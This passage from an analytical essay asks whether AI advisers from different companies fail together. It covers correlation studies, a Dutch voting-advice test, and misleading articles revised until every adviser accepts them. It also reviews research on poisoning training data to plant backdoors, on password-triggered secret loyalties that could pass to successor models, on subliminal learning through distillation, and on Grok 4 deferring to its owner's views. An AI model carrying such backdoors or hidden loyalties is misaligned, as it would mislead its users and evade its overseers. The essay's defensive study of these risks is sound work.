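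Agreement can be useful in other circumstances. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used agreement with other models to choose among 12 solutions that one strong model had written for each reasoning problem. On one benchmark this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a single model acting as checker. The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference from Denisov-Blanch's results. Agreement on one number is decent evidence for it when wrong answers can scatter over thousands of numbers, but agreement is weaker evidence when the only possible verdicts are "misleading" and "not misleading", because models that are wrong must then give the same answer. An adviser that reports the exact figure it found in a study is therefore easier to check against other advisers than one that gives only a verdict.

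Models also disagree with each other. In a study published by the fact-checking company Lenz, Jordanova (2026) had five leading models judge 1,000 claims from the company's users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models failed to reach consensus on 63% of them. Much of this disagreement was between neighbouring verdicts, but on 23% of the claims the two furthest apart differed by at least two points. A user who consulted several of these models would often have seen a sign that the verdict was uncertain. Agreement rates don't measure how often the models were unanimous and wrong.

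### Three forecasters worth 1.2

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports three studies of models as forecasters. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers had become known between 2019 and 2025. A model's error on a question was its estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

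The errors of the three companies' models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Using the formula for the effective number of advisers, the three were worth:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

Spiro estimates that the models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but that is the upper limit for any number of models with a correlation of 0.77 (1/0.77). Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would count as 2.1 independent forecasters.

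Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The mean correlation hardly changed, at 0.78.

However, forecasting errors correlate even when nobody has made a mistake. If two people both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their estimates will both be 50 percentage points too low when it lands heads and 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither could have done better. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore come from events that were hard to foresee. But the models did have room to improve, since their mean squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the Metaculus community's was 0.084.

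The second study tested whether models had begun to pull human forecasters towards the models' errors. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved towards the models' estimates (a correlation of 0.20), but also towards the truth. After Spiro accounted for this, the remaining pull was about 2% of the gap between the community and the models, and not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

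This is weak evidence that there was no pull. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The data are compatible with anything from a slight push away from the models to a pull of 7% of the gap. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and had been forecasting better than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Few people had been using ChatGPT for long by February 2023.

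The third study compared errors by subject. Among questions settled before ChatGPT's release, people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" most on largely the same subjects (a correlation of 0.87). Among questions settled afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but there were only five subjects and 60 questions in the later period, so the change could easily be due to chance. If Spiro is right, a reader who shares a common bias will find that every model confirms it.

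All three models are now old, as are most of those that Kim and colleagues tested. The few results available for newer models do not suggest that they are less alike. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models supplied initial guesses for small statistical analyses, and the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at about 0.96. That figure comes from only 34 guesses at a narrow task, and both models made one particular mistake, confusing a factor's overall link to an outcome with its effect once other factors are taken into account. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that nine leading models, judging as a panel, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

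Small models show a similar pattern on rough numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families. The table shows how much five advisers would be worth at each of these correlations.

| Source | Task | Correlation between different models | Effective number of five advisers | Limit for any number |
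|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Rejecting false claims | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Spiro | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* | Statistical guesses | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A correlation measured on one task can't be assumed to hold for another. Of the four tasks, judging claims is the closest to what a defensive AI does. It also has the lowest correlation, but even there five advisers are equivalent to only two and a half independent ones.

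### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

Models used as advisers also suggest considerations, examples and plans, and these suggestions can be alike without being wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They represented each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then compared the lists. For the 25 models they describe most fully, the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from one company wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

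In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar, because they share a subject and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas exceeded the 0.8 threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remained after this correction. Metaphors for time were also an unusually favourable example of convergence. Even so, 80% of the 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models involved a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

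Everyday advice can be just as uniform. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier questioned 65 models from 30 companies. When he asked what to study, 90% of the answers were computer science. This is one person's experiment, and the advice may be good, but if millions of people follow it, they will compete for the same jobs.

This kind of uniformity could harm the long reflection even if no AI adviser made a factual error. If all the advisers raise the same few considerations about how to divide the resources of the cosmos, people may never hear the ones they all leave out. Measuring how often models make the same errors on exam questions would not reveal the omission.

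### Are the questions just hard?

Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independently written programs fail together for this reason. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) asked how much of the agreement between language models this shared difficulty could explain.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the kind of exam data that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses them to predict the chance that the model answers correctly. Jo and colleagues then checked whether two models were both wrong more often than these predictions implied. Most models seemed strongly correlated when all questions were treated as equally difficult, but most of the excess correlation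 disappeared when difficulty was allowed to vary, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment makes this result less reassuring. They repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, and found no clear correlation between them. When they added other companies' models to the data, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question, the method rates the question as hard, even if the models missed it because of a fault they share. It can therefore fail to detect shared faults when all the models in the data are similar.

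Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right for the 72 mostly commercial models in one dataset. In the other dataset, the 451 mostly open-weight models still formed two groups. These roughly matched who had built the models and what they were built from, rather than strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that these models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any correlation, so researchers have to decide in advance which explanations for agreement to treat as benign.

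Zinner (2026) tested this again in a self-published study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, using the same measure as Goel and colleagues, on which 0 means that two models overlap no more than they would by chance. Across 27,842 questions, the median overlap was 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, so Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. This time a small dependence between families remained, at 0.068 (plausible range 0.039 to 0.093). In both sets of data, the models that tended to fail together were not grouped by company.

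### Shared harm and the value of another brand

The dispute about difficulty runs together two questions: how much harm joint failures do, and whether a different brand would prevent them.

Shared errors do the same harm whatever causes them. In the earlier example, articles with logarithmic charts fooled far more advisers than other articles. The advisers' errors are independent once an analyst accounts for which articles have these charts, so a perfect adjustment for difficulty would leave no excess correlation. But two advisers would still fail together nearly seven times as often as expected from their average error rates. The unadjusted figures are therefore the right ones for estimating how many people will be wrong at once.

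The cause does affect whether it's worth asking another brand. In the same example, a second opinion from another brand still catches about two thirds of the first adviser's errors. It would catch 95% if the two advisers' errors were independent, while an identical adviser would catch none.

If all companies trained their models on the same false history of a river's floods, their advisers might all repeat it. Adding another company's adviser would not help, but checking old newspaper reports or the gauge readings would. If nobody has ever measured how the river behaves when the gates jam, no adviser, hydrologist or court can supply the answer, and the best response is "unknown". Both problems could show up in an exam dataset as difficult questions. To tell them apart, somebody has to test whether a person, a program or a differently trained model can answer the questions that the usual models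 can't.

### Four chatbots and one election

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ran a test of this sort in October 2025, a week before a general election. According to its *AP warns* (2025), the authority compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters to parties based on their views on a list of issues. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and that each had to name the three parties that best matched the policy preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters.

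Chatbots giving voting advice ranked either the hard-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Almost any right-wing preference led to the Party for Freedom and almost any left-wing preference to GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Several other parties hardly appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

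The task's difficulty doesn't explain these errors well, because a simple questionnaire can match voters to parties. The four chatbots come from competing companies in the United States and France, yet a supporter of a small Christian or farmers' party could have consulted all of them without seeing that party named. The authority did not think anyone had intended this and, according to The Jakarta Post (2025), attributed the shortcomings to the way chatbots work. The models may have been trained on far more text about the two parties at the poles than about the others.

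The shared bias moved voters from the centre and the small parties towards two opposing parties. This might have partly cancelled out in a two-way referendum, but it would not in a parliament with many parties, where those in the middle would lose seats. The figures combine the four chatbots, at least one of which was much more biased than the rest, so a voter's choice of chatbot made some difference.

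The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports a similar, later finding from Denmark, where popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favour certain parties when asked whom a user should vote for.

### What a panel looks like to its user

A voter who consults several advisers can see whether they agree, but not how correlated their errors are. Condorcet's 1785 theorem implies that if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that visible disagreement, which they define as at least two advisers on each side, also becomes almost certain as advisers are added.

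With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split in 61% of cases. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel will be split more often than its majority is right. This happens with 14 or more advisers at 70% accuracy, and with six or more at 60%. It never happens at 80% accuracy or above.

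A split is therefore normal and need not mean that the voter's advisers are useless. She can also use the margin to judge how far to trust the majority. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority in an eight-to-six vote is right about 85% of the time, compared with 94% across all votes.

Unanimity is harder to interpret, because five advisers that are all wrong look the same as five that are all right. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes this problem as "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." Suppose each adviser is wrong 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about four times in ten million. If a fifth of each adviser's failures come from a common cause, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.2% of the time, or about 30,000 times as often.

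Sasahara and colleagues suggest that providers look for a "dissent deficit", meaning fewer splits than they would see from independent advisers of the same accuracy. In the five-adviser example, the panel would split on 2.3% of questions if the advisers were independent, but the common cause lowers this to 1.5%. Easy questions also reduce disagreement, so the test needs the same adjustment for question difficulty that caused problems in the exam data.

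Gorbett and colleagues found another way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses consistent errors, such as when two advisers both accept that the barrier makes floods worse and both reject the opposite.

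### A persuader chooses the questions

Average correlations measured on exam questions and forecasts may be a poor guide to how models fail under a deliberate attack. These are not written to deceive anyone, whereas a deliberate persuader looks for whatever fools the most advisers.

Suppose a campaigner has private copies of five advisers, each of which misses 5% of misleading articles, and she keeps rewriting her article until one version gets past all of them. If the advisers' errors are independent and each draft counts as a fresh attempt, she needs about 2.2 million drafts for an even chance of success. If a fifth of each adviser's failures have a common cause, a weakness that can look minor in ordinary use, she needs only about 69.

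In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave five models a small set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that several leading models had got wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, but the models' accuracy was 5.7%. This suggests that questions selected because one group of models got them wrong also tend to mislead other models. The true overlap is probably smaller, however, because the same selection would also favour questions with a wrong official answer, where models that answer correctly are marked wrong.

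Zinner found a more direct sign that attacks can make models fail together. When the input contained severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent. The effect of giving models the same wrong evidence was much less certain, and in the newer group of models the results were compatible with no change. Zinner had also predicted that drawing evidence from different sources would do more to keep models from failing together than replacing one model with another. Both tests contradicted this, which slightly supports using models from several companies.

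An attack can also work on only one model. For example, a dishonest author might exploit an odd phrase that confuses one model but not others. The models' errors under attack would then be less alike than their errors on exams. An argument that relies on a widespread misconception is much more likely to work on all of them. Exam results can't show which kind of attack persuaders will use, and a test that allows only one kind would give a misleading answer.

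### The measurement that would settle it

A better study would test the advisers people use, with search turned on. It would give them new articles, some honest and some misleading, about matters whose truth the researchers know but the advisers cannot look up. Some skilled writers would produce misleading articles without access to any adviser, and others would revise theirs until a single adviser approved them.

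The main result would be the share of one adviser's mistakes that each other adviser catches. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure for pairs of models. Among the questions that at least one of the two gets wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer, and compares this with how often other models that fail on the same question choose the same answer. For advisers, the researchers would also need to ask the first adviser again to see how many of its mistakes were one-off slips. To estimate difficulty without relying on the models, they would need to give every article to hydrologists, ordinary readers and simple programs that check quotations and figures.

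The study would have to be large. If one adviser misses 5% of ordinary misleading articles, and a second adviser misses about a third of those, researchers would need around 345 of the first adviser's mistakes to estimate the second adviser's miss rate on them to within five percentage points. Collecting that many mistakes would take about 6,900 articles. The study would need far fewer tuned articles, since every one included has already fooled one adviser.

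If other companies' advisers caught most of the tuned articles, and clearly more than another adviser from the same company did, the case for using many brands would be strong. If they missed most of what the hydrologists or the simple programs caught, the money would be better spent on different kinds of check. If one adviser rarely approved a misleading article, however long the writers worked on it, relying on a few very good providers would look much safer than the correlations suggest.

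## Can one fault be put into every adviser at once?

Most of the mistakes that models share on exams arise by accident, and a dishonest author has to search for them. But somebody who can influence what an adviser learns or reads can create the mistake he wants. A second provider could protect people if his method affects only one company's models, but some methods affect every company that collects the same web pages or trains on the same rival's answers.

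### Corrupted training data

Developers train base models largely on text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Data poisoning means adding text designed to change how the finished model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them seemed to require an impractical amount of material.

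Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to try to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

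Gibberish is easy to measure, but it wouldn't mislead a voter. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and another that made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Making an adviser approve bad arguments on one subject is a subtler change and may take more documents.

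It's also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive in a commercial product. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into a helpful, cautious assistant, and they considered the earlier evidence inconclusive.

Later work has made the rule about numbers less certain. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a subtle preference during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and found that the attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. If that holds for other subtle faults, a developer could dilute them with clean data. But the software that guards a model may be easy to corrupt. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 finding that 32 poisoned examples were enough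 to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

Using several providers would give little protection against poisoned public web pages if all of them collected those pages. One set of documents could then plant the same backdoor in every model, and one trigger phrase would activate it in all of them. But companies discard different pages and train their models differently afterwards, so some models might end up without the backdoor. Poison in a company's private data is easier to contain. If a dishonest contractor corrupts one provider's fine-tuning examples, other providers' users are safe unless the contractor works for those providers too.

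### Hidden loyalties

A poisoned model could also have a secret loyalty to a person or group. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers such as a foreign state, a company employee or a misaligned AI system. It distinguishes loyalties that need a password to activate from those that don't.

A model whose loyalty needs no password always pursues its hidden goal, and decides for itself when and how to act on it. An adviser of this kind might be less critical of articles that help its patron when it expected that nobody would notice. If the loyalty does need a password, the model behaves normally until the password appears. Forethought also describes a password that only removes a model's safety restrictions, so that it obeys whatever instructions follow. Forethought considers this less worrying than a hidden loyalty but possibly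 harder to defend against.

The difference affects how testers might find the fault. A flip test, which changes only who backs an argument, could reveal a constant lean towards a politician, but not a password that the attacker plans to first use in the week of an election.

Forethought thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. By then a company might leave most of its research to its models. A secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors, so that every later model inherited its loyalty. If the loyalty needed a password to activate it, an insider could put the password into the company's code. Copies of the model that read the password would pass it on to other copies they worked with, until most of them were serving the attacker. A rival company's models would be unaffected in this scenario as long as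 they had no contact with the compromised ones.

Forethought sorts its proposed research by how well companies protect their systems:

| | What the company does | Share of new research effort that Forethought suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Stops anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits finished models, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | About 40% |
| Plan B | The same, without the record of training data | About 55% |
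| Plan C | Only audits finished models | About 5% |

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the model after its audit, so he doesn't need to poison anything. Better machine learning can't fix that, so Forethought gives Plan C little research effort. Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually, but gives it the most effort because companies would probably be relying on it if superhuman AI arrived within a few years.

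The research would be a contest in which one team tries to plant a harmful behaviour in a model and another tries to detect or remove it. When the attackers win, the defenders improve their methods or receive extra powers, such as more computing time, until they win reliably. The defenders could train several known passwords into the model and then train them out again, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's unknown password. They could also look for unusual activity inside the model while it is in use.

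Forethought guessed that tests of a current model's behaviour would probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning a model rarely exposed a planted narrow loyalty, while inspecting its training data did. Forethought may still be right about loyalties that operate all the time. But inspecting the data can also fail, as the preference that Draganov and colleagues planted survived all 11 data defences they tried. This suggests a company should keep the record that Plan A requires and also examine the finished model's internal workings.

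A public product has already shown a mild form of undisclosed deference. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk controlled xAI, which said it had not intended this. Users could at least have noticed a difference by asking another company's chatbot the same question. The same article advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get the tools for testing a model from someone other than its maker.

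A second provider is therefore a good defence against a disloyal employee or owner, as long as it doesn't train its models on the output of the first provider's models.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A student will pick up some of the mistakes in its teacher's answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that it could also pick up traits that aren't mentioned in the answers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

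Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. After this training, the student was much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

The effect was reliable when teacher and student had the same base model, and almost disappeared when a student learned from another company's model. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it generates. When a student with the same starting weights is trained on those numbers, its weights move toward the teacher's, which also strengthens its preference for cats. In a student with different starting weights, the same training need not have that side effect. *Subliminal Learning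 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation by finding that the hidden signal relies partly on features specific to one model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also largely vanished when the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training, as they would between two commercial products.

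*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) disputed part of this in October. It found the effect after retraining a whole model. It also found the effect between models with different starting weights, training text and designs, though it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and the order of their training text, only 19% did, with a typical gain of less than one point. But the largest gain in that second group was 61 points, so a weak average doesn't guarantee that a particular pair of models is safe.

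Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A company that only collects a rival's written answers wouldn't normally get the full probabilities, so the experiments with numbers are closer to its situation. Most of the detailed experiments used models of only 160 million parameters. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general use of language.

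Ordinary sentences can transmit more than numbers can. Draganov and colleagues found that innocent-looking text passed a planted preference between different companies' models, though the strength of the preference varied unpredictably. After training on the same data, one model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers and another in only 6%.

These experiments matter for rival brands because some companies train on their competitors' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT,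 Gemini and Grok. The agencies said such campaigns are the core of these companies' development strategy.

The accusers have commercial and political reasons to stress how much their rivals copied. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, but also said that models commonly learn from one another this way and that American companies do it too, which would make the problem wider. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

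How much a fault would spread this way depends on what the student learns from its teacher. Anthropic found that the three companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. A student that copies only code is unlikely to copy a political bias. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to train its own models on the grades. Grading is closer to what an adviser does, and a student trained this way could adopt its teacher's standards for a good argument, including any blind spots in them.

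New faults could start to spread quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

One proposed defence against distillation could spread faults. The US agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. If the alterations include errors, a rival's adviser may learn those errors and repeat them to people who have never used the American product.

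Two brands with the same base model offer little protection against inherited faults, because even harmless-looking training data may carry a hidden trait from one to the other. Hidden traits are much less likely to pass between brands with separate base models, but one brand can still learn the other's visible mistakes. To judge how independent two advisers are, a buyer would have to know what their developers trained them on as well as who built them.

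### False pages that chatbots read

An adviser that searches the web can pick up a falsehood without retraining. The best-known attempt to exploit this involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites tied to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers.

The latest results are somewhat better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had. Six popular chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions, and on average they debunked the story about three quarters of the time.

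The two figures don't establish a trend. NPR's stories came from three countries and many outlets, and the failures it counted included muddled answers that were partly right. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot did mention that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

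NPR's average also doesn't show how much a second chatbot would help. If each of six chatbots failed on a quarter of questions independently, all six would fail together on about one question in 4,000. If all six repeated the same false stories, they could fail together on one in four. Shared failures become more likely where there are few good sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That should worry voters in a small town more than readers of international news, since ten false pages about a local flood barrier might outnumber everything else written about it.

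Products that searched the web differed widely. Google's AI summaries debunked most of the false stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of the ones they covered. Choosing another provider can therefore help even when the false pages are available to everyone. Good sources can also help all providers at once. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once developers train on them.

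Training material can also influence several models slowly. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control over Chinese-language media, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. No one needs to attack any particular company to cause a bias like this, and switching brands may not remove it.

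### Deceptive inputs that work on several models

A deceptive article or question can also exploit a weakness that an adviser already has. If many models share the weakness, the author can fool people who use different providers without influencing any model's training.

NPR's leading questions are a mild example, because all six chatbots received the same ones. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, the researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All six rejected the premise. Other questions fooled some products, but the differences between Google and Bing show that wording that fools one may not fool another.

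However, these were ordinary questions, and nobody had kept revising them until a model answered wrongly. Whether an article revised to fool one model also fools others depends on whether it exploits a common misconception or an oddity of that model. Zinner's experiments with conflicting instructions suggest that some attacks do work on more than one model.

Distillation may increase this overlap. If a company trains a downloadable model on a leading adviser's verdicts, a dishonest author can practise on the copy in private and then try whichever article works best on the original. If the article fools both, it exploits one weakness that the copy learned from the original, though it would seem to exploit two separate ones.

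### Which adviser is worth attacking

An attacker who compromises a dominant adviser can reach more victims, but the adviser's provider can also afford better security. Which effect matters more depends on how far a fault in one adviser spreads to others.

Suppose that ten million people use advisers, each misled user is worth £1 to an attacker, and one attempt to plant a fault costs him £1 million. Let s be the share of users whose adviser he attacks, q the chance that the attempt succeeds, and t the share of all other users whom the fault then reaches through their own advisers. His expected profit is:

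£10 million × q × [s + t(1 − s)] − £1 million

The table gives the expected number of people he misleads. An attempt pays only if that number is above one million.

| Adviser attacked | Chance of success | Misled if the fault stays in one adviser | Misled if it reaches half of other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of users, weak security | 50% | 0.5 million | 2.75 million |
| 80% of users, weak security | 50% | 4 million | 4.5 million |
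| 80% of users, strong security | 10% | 0.8 million | 0.9 million |

If a fault stays in one adviser, the attacker's gain is proportional to that adviser's share of users. The small adviser isn't worth attacking even with weak security, because the attacker could expect to gain at most half of what he spends. An adviser with eight times as many users must be eight times as hard to break into to be an equally poor target. In the example, strong security is enough to deter him, though not by a wide margin.

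If faults spread, the small adviser becomes the best of the three targets an attacker could realistically find in a market with one well-guarded leader. Attacking it becomes worthwhile once the fault reaches more than about 11% of other users. Everyone is then exposed to the provider with the weakest security, and adding more providers gives the attacker more places to start. In practice, faults probably spread more often from large providers to small ones, since companies prefer to learn from the strongest models. The leader's security therefore matters to its rivals' users too.

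Diversity gives more protection against an attacker who wants to swing a vote, because he needs a majority. With five equally popular advisers, he has to corrupt at least three, assuming corruption doesn't spread between them. If he attacks all five and each attempt has a 25% chance of success, his chance of reaching a majority is about 10%, the same as for one attempt on the large, strongly guarded adviser. So each of the five can be two and a half times as easy to corrupt as the large one before the public is worse off, and the attacker has to make five attempts instead of one.

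This reasoning assumes an outsider who has to break into each company separately. But poisoning pages on the public web takes the same work whether one provider uses them or all do, so splitting the public among more advisers doesn't reduce the attacker's gain unless some providers filter the pages out. Strong security against outsiders also does little to stop an attacker who runs the company. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict limits on access to the training process, including for executives.

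### Finding out how far faults travel

Researchers could begin with models already released. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If faults pass from teacher to student, K3 should repeat Fable 5's particular mistakes more often than K2 does, and the reverse should be true of GPT-4o's mistakes. Researchers would need to compare both with equally capable models that had learned from neither teacher, because strong models tend to make similar mistakes anyway. They would also have to exclude mistakes that are common on the web, since two models could have learned them there separately.

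To test the effect of false pages, researchers could publish a few harmless inventions, such as the history of a village that doesn't exist, and ask every major adviser about them at regular intervals. By asking with web search on and off, they could tell whether an invention had entered a model's training or only its search results. They should report the answers question by question, because readers can't tell from an average whether the advisers repeated the same inventions.

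Poisoning needs a more controlled test. Several developers could each train a small model on the same web text, which would contain a hidden, harmless backdoor. Each developer would use its usual methods to clean the text and turn the model into an assistant. If the backdoor survived in only one or two of the finished models, a second provider would offer real protection against poisoned pages. If it survived in most of them, it would be better to invest in a shared effort to find such pages and in checks that don't rely on a model trained on the web.

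## Do people follow an adviser closely enough to fail with it?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that people do what their adviser tells them. Real users also have their own opinions and talk to their neighbours, and either can keep them from voting wrongly when the adviser's verdict is faulty. How much this helps depends on reliance, the weight a person gives an adviser's verdict compared with their own judgment.

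A shared fault can swing a vote even if most people don't follow the adviser. Suppose 70% of people would judge the flood barrier correctly on their own. The adviser gets it wrong, a share f of the public follows it, and everyone else judges alone. The share of people who end up wrong is f + 0.3(1 − f), which passes one half once f exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If only 60% would judge correctly on their own, the threshold falls to about 17%.

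A 50% cap on any adviser's market share looks too high, because it prevents a mistaken majority only if everyone else is right. If three quarters of an adviser's users follow it, and 70% of everyone else judges correctly, a market share of about 38% is enough for one fault to leave most voters with the wrong answer.

### How many people ask, and how many act

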